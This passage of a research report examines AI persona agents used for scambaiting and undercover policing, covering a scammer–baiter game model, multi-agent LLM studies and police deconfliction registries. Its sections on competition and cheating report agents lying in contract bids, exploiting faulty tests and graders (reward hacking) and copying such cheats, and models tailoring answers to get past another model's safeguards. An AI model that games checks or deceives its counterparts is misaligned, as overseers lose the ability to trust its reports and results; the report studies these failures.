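| Start | none | 70% | 82% |
| 1 | Yellow | 54% | 67% |
| 2 | Green | 80% | 88% |
| 3 | Red | 40% | 51% |
| 4 | Yellow | 25% | 33% |

The last column uses the model's formula for the first two steps between stages, 1/(1 + e^(−5(p − 0.40))), which makes a confident scammer more likely to advance to the next stage. The simulations also round beliefs to ten levels and change the signal probabilities according to what the baiter has just done. For example, a direct question about an account makes a red signal more likely.

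After four turns, the scammer in this example thinks the other party is probably a baiter, but it may stay because of the payoffs. It loses five points per turn if the other party is a baiter and none if the other party is a victim. It gains 100 points if a victim pays and loses 20 if it abandons the conversation. If it sees a 25% chance that the other party is a victim, it expects to lose 3.7 points by staying one more turn. If it leaves, it immediately loses 20 points and gives up the chance of being paid by a victim.

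The baiter's position is simpler. It earns three points for every turn the scammer stays and 150 if it captures a mule account. It chooses its replies based on the stage and the scammer's last action. It has no belief to revise, because the model assumes the other party is a scammer.

Together these incentives can produce a mutual deception spiral. A convincing reply from the baiter raises the scammer's belief, which makes the scammer more likely to invest in the next stage, and that stage gives the baiter something new to play along with. The spiral ends when enough bad signals accumulate, when the scammer discloses an account, or when the conversation reaches the 25-turn limit.

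### When scamming stops paying

Satyam and colleagues worked backwards from the last turn to find the best action for each side in each situation, adjusting the two strategies to each other until neither changed much. They then simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting. In the baseline case, baiters obtained an account in 22.9% of their conversations, and scammers extracted payment from 53.4% of the victims they reached. Scammers abandoned 14.8% of all conversations. On average, they lost 32 points per baiter and gained 53 per victim.

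As baiters became more common, scammers earned less, and their average profit turned negative when baiters made up between 55% and 60% of contacts, but their behaviour changed well before that. As baiters rose from 5% to 80% of contacts, the share of conversations that scammers abandoned rose from under 1% to 77.6%, and the share of baiters who obtained an account fell from 39.4% to 3.5%.

Bayes' rule explains most of why two deceiving agents keep each other engaged. When only 5% of contacts are baiters, a scammer starts out 95% confident that it has found a victim, and a red signal on the first turn lowers that only to 76%. When 80% are baiters, even a green signal on the first turn raises its confidence only to 47%. Scammers who expect baiters leave early, before disclosing anything.

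Operators who want information and operators who want to drive scammers out of business would choose different numbers of baiters. The number of accounts captured peaked at roughly 81 per 1,000 contacts, when baiters made up about 45% of contacts. Beyond that point, adding baiters made scamming less profitable, but fewer accounts were captured. Until baiters were very common, scammers still got money from about half of the victims they reached, so the protection came almost entirely from scammers reaching fewer victims.

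Getting baiters to make up 55% of a scammer's contacts may be more attainable than it seems, because scammers don't choose their contacts at random. CHATTERBOX's 37 personas drew an average of 128 scammer accounts each in seven weeks, so a modest number of attractive personas can take up much of scammers' attention. Nobody has measured what share of any scammer's contacts are baiters today.

The threshold also depends on numbers that the researchers chose. They adjusted the scammer's cost per turn and the penalty for leaving to bring the results close to those of the email deployment. The share of scammers who answer a first message came directly from that deployment. They invented the signal probabilities, picking values that would let beliefs shift gradually over several turns. The paper also gives the scammer's average baseline profit as 28 points in one place and about 15 in another,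 without explaining the difference. The finding that a threshold exists is more believable than its location, since a scammer who loses money on baiters and makes money on victims must break even at some point.

The penalty for leaving deserves particular doubt because it is a major reason scammers keep talking. A scammer who is certain that the other party is a baiter loses five points a turn by staying, so the penalty for leaving equals the loss from four more turns. A real scammer who stops answering an email loses very little. Satyam and colleagues tested scammers with different habits. Cautious ones, who left at the first bad signs, gave an account to 9.9% of the baiters they met, while persistent ones, who never left, gave one to 33.1%. The persistent scammers earned only slightly more than ordinary ones, so a scammer who stays to the end may be making a mistake.

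In longer simulations, each scammer had 50 mule accounts and the defenders had 1,000 email identities. Neither side could replace what it lost. The scammer always ran out first, which is unsurprising given those numbers. When the same number of baiters were spread among eight times as many contacts, the scammer got through 3,934 conversations before running out, compared with 1,077.

### Whether the arms race favours defenders

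Satyam and colleagues represent technical progress with two parameters, mimicry and detection, which each run from 0 to 1. Mimicry moves a baiter's signal probabilities towards a victim's. At 0.5 they are halfway there, so the baiter's chance of producing a red signal falls from 30% to 17.5%. Detection makes both types easier to identify by moving victims towards always producing green and baiters towards always producing red. At 0.5, with no mimicry, a baiter produces red 65% of the time.

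Raising mimicry alone to 0.75 increased the share of baiters who obtained an account from 22.9% to 51.8%. Raising detection alone to 1 reduced it to 2.4%. Satyam and colleagues conclude that when both sides improve at the same pace, the arms race favours the defender under their baseline parameters. They support this with four simulated settings, the first of which is the baseline:

| Detection | Mimicry | Baiters who obtained an account |
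|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 23.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 30.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 36.7% |

Mimicry is ahead of detection in every row after the first. The simulations therefore show that defenders do better when they improve faster than scammers, which is much less surprising. If both parameters are set to 0.5 in the paper's formulas, a baiter's average signal counts against it at least as strongly as it did at the start, so there is no obvious reason to expect more disclosures. The two parameters also don't share a unit. Nobody knows whether raising mimicry from 0.25 to 0.50 takes a week or several years of work, or whether the same increase in detection would take as long.

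The simulations suggest that scammers' profits hardly depend on this contest. Profits stayed between about 12 and 20 points across all the combinations in which disclosure ranged from 2.4% to 51.8%. Better detection mainly protected the scammer's accounts.

Scammers have the advantage more often in a different simulation published a month earlier, *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026). Language models played both sides of 300 simulated phone calls. The scammer tried to get a full set of card details, while the baiter tried to keep the call going for 50 turns. The scammer won 59.3% of the calls, but the figure ranged from 41% when DeepSeek's model played both parts to 88% when Mixtral did.

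The two games reward different things, so these results don't refute the claim that defenders have the advantage. Basta and colleagues gave the scammer 15 points for hanging up, while Satyam and colleagues took away 20. Basta and colleagues also counted card details as a gain for the scammer even when the baiter had made them up and they were worthless. They left out the scammer's uncertainty about whom it was talking to, which is central to the other model. The disagreement shows how much the outcome depends on the payoffs and on which language model is playing. Neither team tested its game against real scammers.

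### Two baiters who take each other for scammers

Neither model includes a conversation between two baiters. The behavior described below is an inference from the rules that Satyam and colleagues gave their agents, and nobody has reported two automated baiters acting this way.

Suppose two baiters from different operators meet and each takes the other for a scammer. Each earns three points a turn for keeping the other occupied, and neither incurs the scammer's five-point penalty, because neither is a scammer. The model allows only the scammer to abandon a conversation, so a baiter can't leave. Adding an exit worth zero points would not help, since one more turn is always worth three. The other party's messages can't change a baiter's behavior either, because baiters in the model have no beliefs about whom they are talking to. Both would continue to the 25-turn limit and collect about 43 points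 each, after the model's 5% discount for each later turn, even though the conversation achieved nothing.

When a scammer talks to a baiter, the scammer's doubts eventually give it a reason to leave, which ends the conversation. Two baiters can keep talking because doubt gives neither of them a reason to leave.

Siadati and colleagues found that their baiting system often repeated the same few requests, asking for an account number or writing "let me know where to send the money". Two such agents would probably each ask the other where to send money that neither had. A human reader might notice this within a few messages, but a program that counts turns would record the conversation as a success. Siadati and colleagues use conversation length as one measure of how well a system works.

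The pair might also produce false intelligence. Several of the volunteers Alsyefi and colleagues interviewed keep invented bank details ready for their personas. If one baiter offered such details and a second recorded them as a mule account, the second baiter's operator could report them to a bank. At best the bank would waste some time looking for an account that doesn't exist, and at worst the number would belong to an uninvolved customer.

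Two systems like CHATTERBOX would never contact each other, because neither writes first. A system that writes first could contact one that waits, since some addresses on its list may not belong to scammers. Siadati and colleagues took their addresses from spam traps and other scambaiting platforms, so they had good reason to think, but could not be certain, that the addresses belonged to scammers. Alsyefi and colleagues mention similar cases by phone, in which scammers spoofed scambaiters' leaked numbers and other scambaiters then called those numbers, believing they belonged to scammers. People can clear up such a mistake if one of them is willing to admit to being a scambaiter, which an AI scambaiter could not do if it were instructed never to reveal itself.

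The human reviewers in all three deployments would probably have caught a meeting of this kind. CHATTERBOX's reviewers, for example, had to end any conversation that did not clearly look like a scam. But reviewers also keep these systems small. Yao and colleagues limited themselves to about 50 conversations because someone had to read every message, and Spokoyny and colleagues expect to reduce the human effort per conversation as they gain experience. An operator who has removed the reviewers won't notice such a meeting from the cost of the language model, which averaged little more than two dollars a day for CHATTERBOX.

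Suppose the payoffs change so that each turn costs the operator one point and earns three points only if the other party really is a scammer. Leaving aside the prize for capturing an account, staying is worthwhile only while the chance that the other party is a scammer is above one in three. The baiter therefore has a reason to leave only if its turns cost something and it has some doubt about the other party. If a turn cost only a hundredth of a point, staying would be worthwhile until that chance fell to one in 300, so agents that are cheap to run need a fixed cap on conversation length more than expensive ones do.

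According to Spokoyny and colleagues, Nigerian scammers use the codeword "alaye" early in a conversation so that they can recognise each other and avoid wasting time. When one of them tried it on CHATTERBOX, the agent replied that it wasn't familiar with the word. The codeword works among people who know it and have no reason to continue once they recognise each other, but anyone can use it now that it has been published.

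Language models may not follow incentives as consistently as the theoretical model's baiters do. Some drop their assigned role and take on the other party's, a failure called echoing. This could end a conversation between two baiters early or turn it into something neither operator intended.

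## How language-model agents behave when the other party is also an agent

Tests in which a language model talks to a person can miss some of the failures that occur when it talks to another model. A person who notices something odd will often object, but another agent may go along with it.

### Losing a role

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents hold more than 2,500 conversations. In most of them, one agent represented a customer and the other a seller, each with its own instructions, tools and private measure of a good deal. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer, which differed in model and in how much they reasoned before answering, with three versions of the seller. They ran the resulting 66 configurations in three markets: hotel rooms, cars and supply-chain purchasing. They also tested a consultation between a doctor and a patient.

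Echoing was common. In one conversation the customer's agent began talking like the hotel's and proposed a package. The hotel's agent didn't correct it, and accepted the package. Across models and markets the rate ran from 5% to 70%, although a few of the individual figures fall slightly outside that range:

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the market |
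| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the market |
| Llama 3.1 (two sizes) | 9% and 12% on average |
| GPT-4o | 17% in supply chains, 25% in hotels, 58% in car sales |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the market |

Another model, GPT-4o, made these judgements after reading each whole conversation, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150.

Models that reasoned before answering echoed slightly less often than the others (in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7%), and longer reasoning made almost no difference. Even when the researchers told some customer agents that they represented only the customer and weren't responsible for the hotel's revenue, Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two-thirds of conversations.

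The transaction outcomes alone would not have revealed the echoing. About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the study looked for echoing only among those. A customer's agent that starts speaking for the hotel still ends up with a booking, which both systems record as a sale. The terms may be worse, but only the customer has a reason to complain.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, counting each agent's turns separately. Scambaiting conversations often last much longer. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried reminding agents of their roles every few turns, but this made the conversations disorderly. They got better results by requiring each agent to fill in two fields for every reply, one for its role and one for its message, which reduced echoing to 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so it isn't comparable with the 32.8% average, which includes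 the Gemini models.

This remedy could suit a persona agent because the other party sees only the message, not the role field. But the operator would have to decide what to write in that field. A police agent posing as a 14-year-old boy has two roles, the boy and the investigator, and could lose either one. Someone would probably notice if it stopped sounding like the boy, but the transcript might look normal if it kept the boy's voice and stopped acting as an investigator. Each agent in the experiment had only one role, so the results don't show how well the remedy would work for an agent with two.

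All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5's low rates give some reason to expect less echoing from newer models, but the older GPT-4.1 did nearly as well. An operator would need to test the model it uses.

### Telling an agent from a person

An agent that recognised another agent could stop and alert its operator. Models can sometimes recognise an AI from a transcript, but a persona makes this much harder. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave models 557 pairs of conversations from an earlier experiment in which people questioned a human and an AI and tried to tell them apart. The model had to pick the conversation with the human in each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

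Some of the AIs in the original experiment had instructions to play an introverted, nerdy college student. These had a large effect on the judges:

| Judge | Correct when the AI had no persona | Correct when it had one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| People in the original experiment | 68.5% | 39.9% |

When the AI adopted a persona, two strong models were only slightly better than chance at identifying it, and people judged it to be the human more often than not. Longer conversations didn't reliably help. The test was also easier than a real encounter in two respects. The judges knew that exactly one conversation in each pair involved an AI, and the questioners had been trying to expose it, which an unsuspecting scammer or officer would not do.

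GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in word choice, did better. It was right 89% of the time overall, and personas made little difference to its results. Its accuracy fell to 77% when it classified one conversation at a time, as an operator would need it to. If it is equally accurate for people and AIs, and one contact in 100 is a persona agent, only about one in 30 of the contacts it flags would be an agent. If agents made up one in six contacts, as they might among conversations that last, about 41% of flagged contacts would be agents. That might be enough to decide which conversations a person should read, but it would be a poor basis for ending them automatically.

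Experiments suggest that many models assume by default that they are talking to a person, although pairwise tests can't show whether they do. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put people and AIs in four-member chat rooms for three minutes, then asked every member who the humans were. People scored 72% and the AIs 47%, largely because the AIs called too many of the others human. Only 17 people took part, and the models were small. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with recorded speech, nine AI judges averaged 45% and people 73%, and several of the AIs classified most conversations as human. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a social game in which three models beat chance but often did little better than a judge that always answered "human".

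Most of these judges were weaker than current models, so the exact scores may be out of date. The bias matters more for collisions, because a persona agent that assumes everyone is human has no reason to look for signs of another operation.

Operators also try to remove the signs that an agent is an AI. In the chat rooms, the AIs' messages were more than three times as long as people's and had about half as many spelling mistakes. When Gressel and colleagues built their own persona agent, they designed it to avoid sending long, flawless messages, replying instantly and always waiting for the other party to start a conversation. A detector that relied on those habits would catch only the agents of careless operators.

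Recognising a model from the same family is a separate skill. In Choi, Li and colleagues' *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025), models read answers by other models and chose which of five families had written them. Many identified their own family more than 90% of the time. Part of this may be a habit of guessing their own family, since the GPT models scored only 0.37 out of 1 on mathematics by a measure that also penalises false alarms. Models generally did poorly with other families, with 34% accuracy for models released before the judge's training data ended and 15% for later ones, compared with 20% for random guessing. Two operators who happened to use the same model might therefore have some chance of noticing, but operators using different models would have much less evidence for identifying each other's.

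### When agents say what they are

An agent can easily recognize another agent that declares itself. The developers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko demonstrated this in February 2025 with GibberLink, which they built at a London hackathon held by the voice company ElevenLabs. In their video, a voice agent calls a hotel on behalf of a man planning his wedding and says that it is an AI agent. The hotel's voice agent replies that it is one too and offers to switch to a more efficient way of talking, and the two continue in rapid beeps.

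The beeps came from ggwave, an existing program that encodes text as sound, and were not a secret language the agents had invented. The developers had planned the switch. They gave both agents a function that started ggwave and told them to use it once an agent realised that the other party was an AI and the other party had agreed to switch. The models wrote the conversation and decided when those conditions were met.

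GibberLink shows that two cooperative agents can change protocol in seconds if both have the necessary software and at least one is willing to say it is an AI. Persona agents can't meet the second condition without ending their cover. Anyone can also claim to be an AI, so the claim doesn't show whether the other party is an ally. Allies need a proof of identity that outsiders can neither read nor copy, which is a problem for cryptography.

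### Whether recognition makes agents cooperate

Telling a model that its partner is an AI, or a copy of itself, can change its behaviour considerably, but not in a consistent direction. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round, both players receive 10 points and put some of them into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If a player contributes C points and the two together contribute T, that player's gain is

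(10 − C) + 1.6·T/2

Each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner. The pair earns the most if both contribute everything, but each player would individually earn more by contributing nothing.

The researchers told models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or a model with their own name. In the first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, so the second description was false. When both had instructions to favour the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round on average when told it was playing itself than when told it was playing another AI agent, and Sonnet 4 contributed 0.4 less. When both had instructions to be selfish, each contributed about 3 points more when told it was playing itself.

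Small changes to the set-up affected the results. With reworded instructions and no reminders of the partner's name, the increase for the selfish pair shrank to about half a point or less. Four real copies of Sonnet 4, instructed to favour the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing with copies of themselves. Many of the differences in the study were not statistically significant. Long and Teplica caution against generalising from their game to real risks, and none of their models believed it was playing a person.

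*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) compared how models play against people and against AIs, using a game that measures reasoning rather than cooperation. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone expects everyone else to reason perfectly, they all choose 0. Of 28 models, 21 changed their guesses depending on the opponent, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Kim calls this self-awareness, but a simpler explanation is that the models expected AIs to follow the logic further than people do. A persona agent that recognised another agent might similarly treat it as a more calculating opponent.

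Knowing a partner's identity can also help an agent exploit that partner. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, models wrote better mathematical explanations for some weaker models when they knew which model would read them, raising the reader's accuracy by up to 10%. They also used that knowledge to tailor answers to a judge's preferences and to get past another model's safeguards. The effect of recognition therefore depends on the agent's goal. Two police agents might use it to avoid interfering with each other, while a scammer's agent might use it to choose a better attack.

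Other influences can matter at least as much. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played 38 games against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, Anthropic's models cooperated in 69–72% of rounds and Google's in 8–57%. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation, played generously and showed positive emotion. A well-designed persona displays these qualities, so two friendly personas could draw each other into closer cooperation without either recognising what the other is.

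### Deception under competition

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents fall into a mutual deception spiral. Agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had access to its real abilities and costs, while the client saw only the bidders' claims. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor, which had access to the private facts and counted the false claims.

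The six models bidding for contracts made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions, even without permission to deceive. After one session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained deception then rose from 64% to 78%, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%. The other five models also deceived more often and won more contracts.

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which rival strategies can't displace, but a single revision is too little evidence for that. Some agents instructed to revise towards honesty also won often, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won every contract. However, the honest strategies transferred less well to new scenarios than the deceptive ones. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen's honest strategy won 67% of contracts, while its deceptive one won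 all of them.

The same experiments roughly test whether arguing with a rival increases lying. In some sessions bidders submitted one proposal each, and in others they could challenge each other over several turns. With permission to deceive, they made an average of about 3.6 false claims per session in the first format and 4.2 in the second. Without permission, the averages were about 3.3 and 3.2. The comparison is imperfect, since longer sessions leave more room for claims and the researchers paired the models differently. The results suggest that argument alone may not increase lying, but persona agents belong with the more worrying group, the bidders permitted to deceive, because their operators have told them to deceive.

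In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had Llama 3.2 agents play 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players without being voted out. The impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and rarely lied outright. They became more deceptive under suspicion, but this rarely helped them win. Llama 3.2 is much weaker than the models in the bidding experiments, so the difference in results may come from the model as much as the game.

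In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) let players in a game about shared resources announce whom they planned to attack. Some players misled their neighbours even without permission to lie. Permission mainly increased bluffing and attacks on someone other than the announced target, and had less effect on direct betrayal. Given these and the bidding results, it is unsafe to assume that an agent will be honest about everything its cover does not require it to hide.

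Researchers can also mistake ordinary interaction for conflict. Wikipedia has long used bots for routine editing and requires them to declare themselves. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often these bots reversed each other's edits during Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, each bot reversed other bots' edits an average of 105 times, compared with an average of three for people. The study attracted attention as evidence that even benign bots could fight for years.

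Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the claim later that year by looking at the purpose of the edits. They found that genuine conflicts were rare and that the overwhelming majority of the apparent fights were routine, often productive work. If editors rename an article, for example, a bot updates the pages that point to the old name. If they later restore the name, another bot reverses those changes, and both bots have worked as intended. Geiger and Halfaker could tell this because the bots left public notes explaining their edits. Two persona agents leave no such notes, and each operator knows the purpose of only one side of the conversation.

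### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other without anyone intending it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each model session as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules prohibited tricks and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

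Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection, since an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission and that the record shows agents a method they might not have found. The results support both explanations, because agents copied the same cheat less often when its label changed, but many still copied it.

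Timing determined how much a warning helped. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, however, agents who had seen a cheat accepted cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

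Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials and never copied an accepted cheat, so an operator's choice of model could matter a lot.

Cheating has also spread among agents without anyone deliberately introducing it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind report on 100 agents working together on 71 mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the trick had spread through a shared library, and the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* analyses another incident, in which agents found exploits on a message board that other agents were using. The foundation points out that an agent would probably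 not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board changed the agents' behaviour.

For persona agents, the risk is greatest within a single operation. Agents from rival operations don't normally share records, but an operator might store successful conversations as examples for its other agents. If one police persona pressures a suspect into making an incriminating offer and the system records the result as a success, other personas could copy the method, much as Vaid's agents copied accepted code. A person would need to review such conversations before the system shares them, because a later correction may not stop the copying. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

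### How much applies to persona agents

The recognition results probably carry over best to the field, because recognizing an AI is harder there than in the laboratory. The judges in most of these experiments knew that some participants were AIs, whereas a persona agent usually isn't told to consider that possibility. Newer models may be better judges, but operators can also use them for their personas.

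It is harder to say how often a persona agent would lose its role. The agent that Gressel and colleagues ran stayed convincing for a week, which suggests that a carefully built system can avoid the problem for much longer than seven turns. But its partners were people, so it wasn't tested in conversations between agents, where Shekkizhar and colleagues found echoing. The game scores are the least useful for prediction, because a police agent doesn't receive points for each act of cooperation, and changes in wording were enough to reverse or erase some of the effects.

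None of these experiments tested two agents that both had false identities and did not know the other might be an agent. Anthropic warns on its *Frontier Red Team* page that conversations between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well. An operator could study part of the problem now, at little cost and without revealing anything to outsiders, by letting two of its own personas meet on a private server and having someone read their conversation.

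## Registries that detect overlapping operations

An operator can use a list to keep its own personas apart, but two operators need a way to compare their lists. American police already use a registry to do this for undercover officers. Before a raid or a drug purchase, an officer enters the plan, and the registry checks it against other agencies' plans and alerts both agencies if two overlap. A registry for persona agents could use much of the same design, though it could also have some of the same weaknesses.

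### How the American systems work

Three registries cover the country. Regional Information Sharing Systems (RISS), a federally funded network of six centres that supports police investigations, runs RISSafe. Case Explorer belongs to the Washington/Baltimore office of the High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA) program, which funds joint drug task forces in 33 regions. Nine other regional offices jointly own SAFETNet. The Office of National Drug Control Policy's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas Program 2026 Report to Congress* (2026) gives the number of regions that use each system:

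| System | Regions | How officers usually learn of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Case Explorer | 15 | Automatic email, which a watch centre sometimes follows up |
| RISSafe | 9 | Staff at a watch centre contact them |
| SAFETNet | 9 | Automatic email, which a watch centre sometimes follows up |

All three carry out event deconfliction, which checks whether officers will be near each other at the same time. The two Detroit crews that fought at a suspected drug house needed this check. Target deconfliction checks whether investigators are interested in the same person, phone number or vehicle, even if they never go near each other. Event and target conflicts often overlap. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Officer Safety Event Deconfliction Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), officers who enter an event often discover that another agency is investigating the same suspect.

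For an event check, an officer enters the type of operation, the date and time, the exact address, any staging areas, and a contact person with a mobile number. These fields appear in the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Model Law Enforcement Event Deconfliction Act* (2021), a draft law for state legislatures. The officer may also set a search radius, which could be under 10 feet in a high-rise building and several miles in the countryside. A wide radius allows for changes of plan. For example, if the officer has searched within two miles and an informant moves the meeting half a mile, the officer already knows whether another agency has planned something there.

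According to *RISSafe*, an information card for officers from Regional Information Sharing Systems, mapping software then verifies the address, and the officer receives confirmation that RISSafe has accepted the entry. Officers can't see each other's entries. If two events conflict, an alarm goes off at a watch centre, where staff are on duty around the clock and notify both agencies.

When two entries match, each officer receives the other's name, agency and phone number, plus an identifying number. They must call each other before either operation begins, and they decide how much to share. This kind of registry is a pointer system, which shows two parties that their entries match and whom to call, but not the details of each other's cases.

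The owners connected the three registries through software called the Partner Deconfliction Interface. When an officer enters an event in RISSafe, the interface also searches Case Explorer and SAFETNet and returns any conflict, so nobody has to merge the databases. SAFETNet consisted of separate regional copies, and New York's was not yet connected in 2016. A Bureau of Justice Assistance web page still describes that work as under way, though the page may be out of date.

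Target checks mostly use other databases. DOJ OIG and DHS OIG's *A Joint Review of Law Enforcement Cooperation on the Southwest Border* (2019) explains that agents of the Justice and Homeland Security departments must use DICE, which compares phone numbers, email addresses, bank accounts and licence plates. DICE is also a pointer system. RISS has its own database of suspects, RISSIntel. Case Explorer compares the people, phones and vehicles in its users' case files but leaves out unconfirmed tips, according to Washington/Baltimore HIDTA's *Case Explorer*.

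In 2025 the owners of RISSIntel and Case Explorer also connected their systems. Washington/Baltimore HIDTA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the result, the National Case Coordination System, as a way to find overlapping cases across the country without a central repository. Chicago HIDTA's *Event & Case Deconfliction* includes online accounts among the identifiers that agencies should check, so American police already have places to enter a suspect's account name.

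### From invitation to requirement

RISSafe opened to police nationwide on 4 July 2008. Participation was largely voluntary. In October 2013, a council of federal, state and local police representatives urged every agency to join one of the three systems. The Criminal Intelligence Coordinating Council's *A Call to Action* (2013) also supported connecting them.

The rules became stricter after Operation Fast and Furious, in which one agency's main targets were another agency's informants. The Justice Department's Inspector General recommended a working group on deconfliction, and in May 2014 the department required its own agencies to run target and event checks. Homeland Security adopted a nearly identical policy in October 2016. Neither policy applied to state or local police.

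The model act of 2021 would close that gap in any state that adopted it. Officers would have to enter each event as early as practicable, which the experts who advised on the draft suggested should be at least two hours ahead. An officer who received an alert and made no good-faith effort to resolve the conflict could face sanctions. The drafters argued for a legal duty because some agencies still did not use the systems and preventable incidents still occurred.

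### What the usage figures mean

The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Government figures show police nearly trip over one another* quotes an unnamed government official as saying that seven in twenty police operations conflict with another. The article gives a total of 750,000 operations entered in RISSafe between the summer of 2008 and the autumn of 2014. Official figures in an undated fact sheet from Regional Information Sharing Systems show a similar proportion, with more than 300,000 operations and more than 100,000 conflicts, from over 1,170 agencies.

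The ratio is probably about right, but a conflict is less alarming than the ACLU of Massachusetts headline implies. It means only that two entries were close enough in time and place, so a wider search radius produces more conflicts. RISSafe also accepts large public events, and the 2013 call to action told officers to check whether each match was an actual conflict. The ratio also doesn't give the share of operations affected. Each conflict involves at least two operations, so 100,000 conflicts could involve 200,000 of the 300,000 operations, or far fewer if some operations conflicted many times.

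Case Explorer's figures are newer but no easier to interpret. Washington/Baltimore HIDTA reports 85,314 "events deconflicted" and 313,389 "investigative matches" nationwide. If an event counts as deconflicted when an officer checks it and finds nothing, the first number measures how much officers use the system, not how often operations conflict. The office's regional figures are more informative. Its *2025 W/B HIDTA Program Effectiveness* (2026) reports that the region's task forces found shared contacts involving 86 trafficking or money-laundering organisations in 2025, a year in which they investigated 247. Overlapping investigations seem to be common even within one region.

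These figures don't measure how many injuries the registries prevented. To measure that, someone would have to estimate what officers would have done without an alert, or compare similar regions with and without a registry. It is also unclear how many injuries there are to prevent. The model act cites averages of more than 50,000 assaults on officers and 163 deaths a year, but these totals don't separate out the harm that officers do to each other.

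### Why overlapping cases still went wrong

The best evidence of failure comes from the Mexican border, where the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) pursue many of the same crimes. The inspectors general of their parent departments surveyed all 2,948 agents stationed there in 2017, and 980 replied. Of those who replied, 44% had shared a target with the other agency. Over the previous three years, 37% had experienced at least one failure by the other agency to check a target, check an event or share information. Twenty-nine agents reported incidents in which agents mistook each other for criminals, and 55 reported that a failure had exposed a confidential source. The percentages are rough, because agents with a grievance may have been more likely to reply and respondents were describing the other agency's failures.

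In one case, HSI agents raided a home in a child pornography investigation, and FBI agents later raided the same home. The residents showed the FBI agents the HSI team's business cards. Both agencies used the same local registry, which let users keep an entry for 24 hours, six months or five years. HSI kept its entries for only 24 hours, so none remained for the FBI to find. The FBI paid the owner about $3,000 for the damage.

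In another case, an HSI agent reported that the FBI went ahead with an operation without calling, even though the agent had entered the target in DICE. The FBI seized the evidence, and HSI had to close its case. During a kidnapping investigation, FBI agents drew their weapons on HSI agents they mistook for suspects. They had not checked the event for conflicts because the case was moving too fast.

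Agents also left some cases out deliberately. The suspects in a corruption investigation may be police officers with access to the registry, so an entry could warn them. Agents sometimes used a more discreet service within the Drug Enforcement Administration for these cases. DOJ OIG and DHS OIG also found that nearly half of the agents they interviewed were unaware of the departmental policies that required checks, and 143 survey respondents did not check targets in any electronic system.

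### What a persona registry would compare

A registry for persona agents would list identifiers that the other party can see, such as account names, phone numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Matching by place and time makes little sense because a persona agent has no street address and can be active at any hour.

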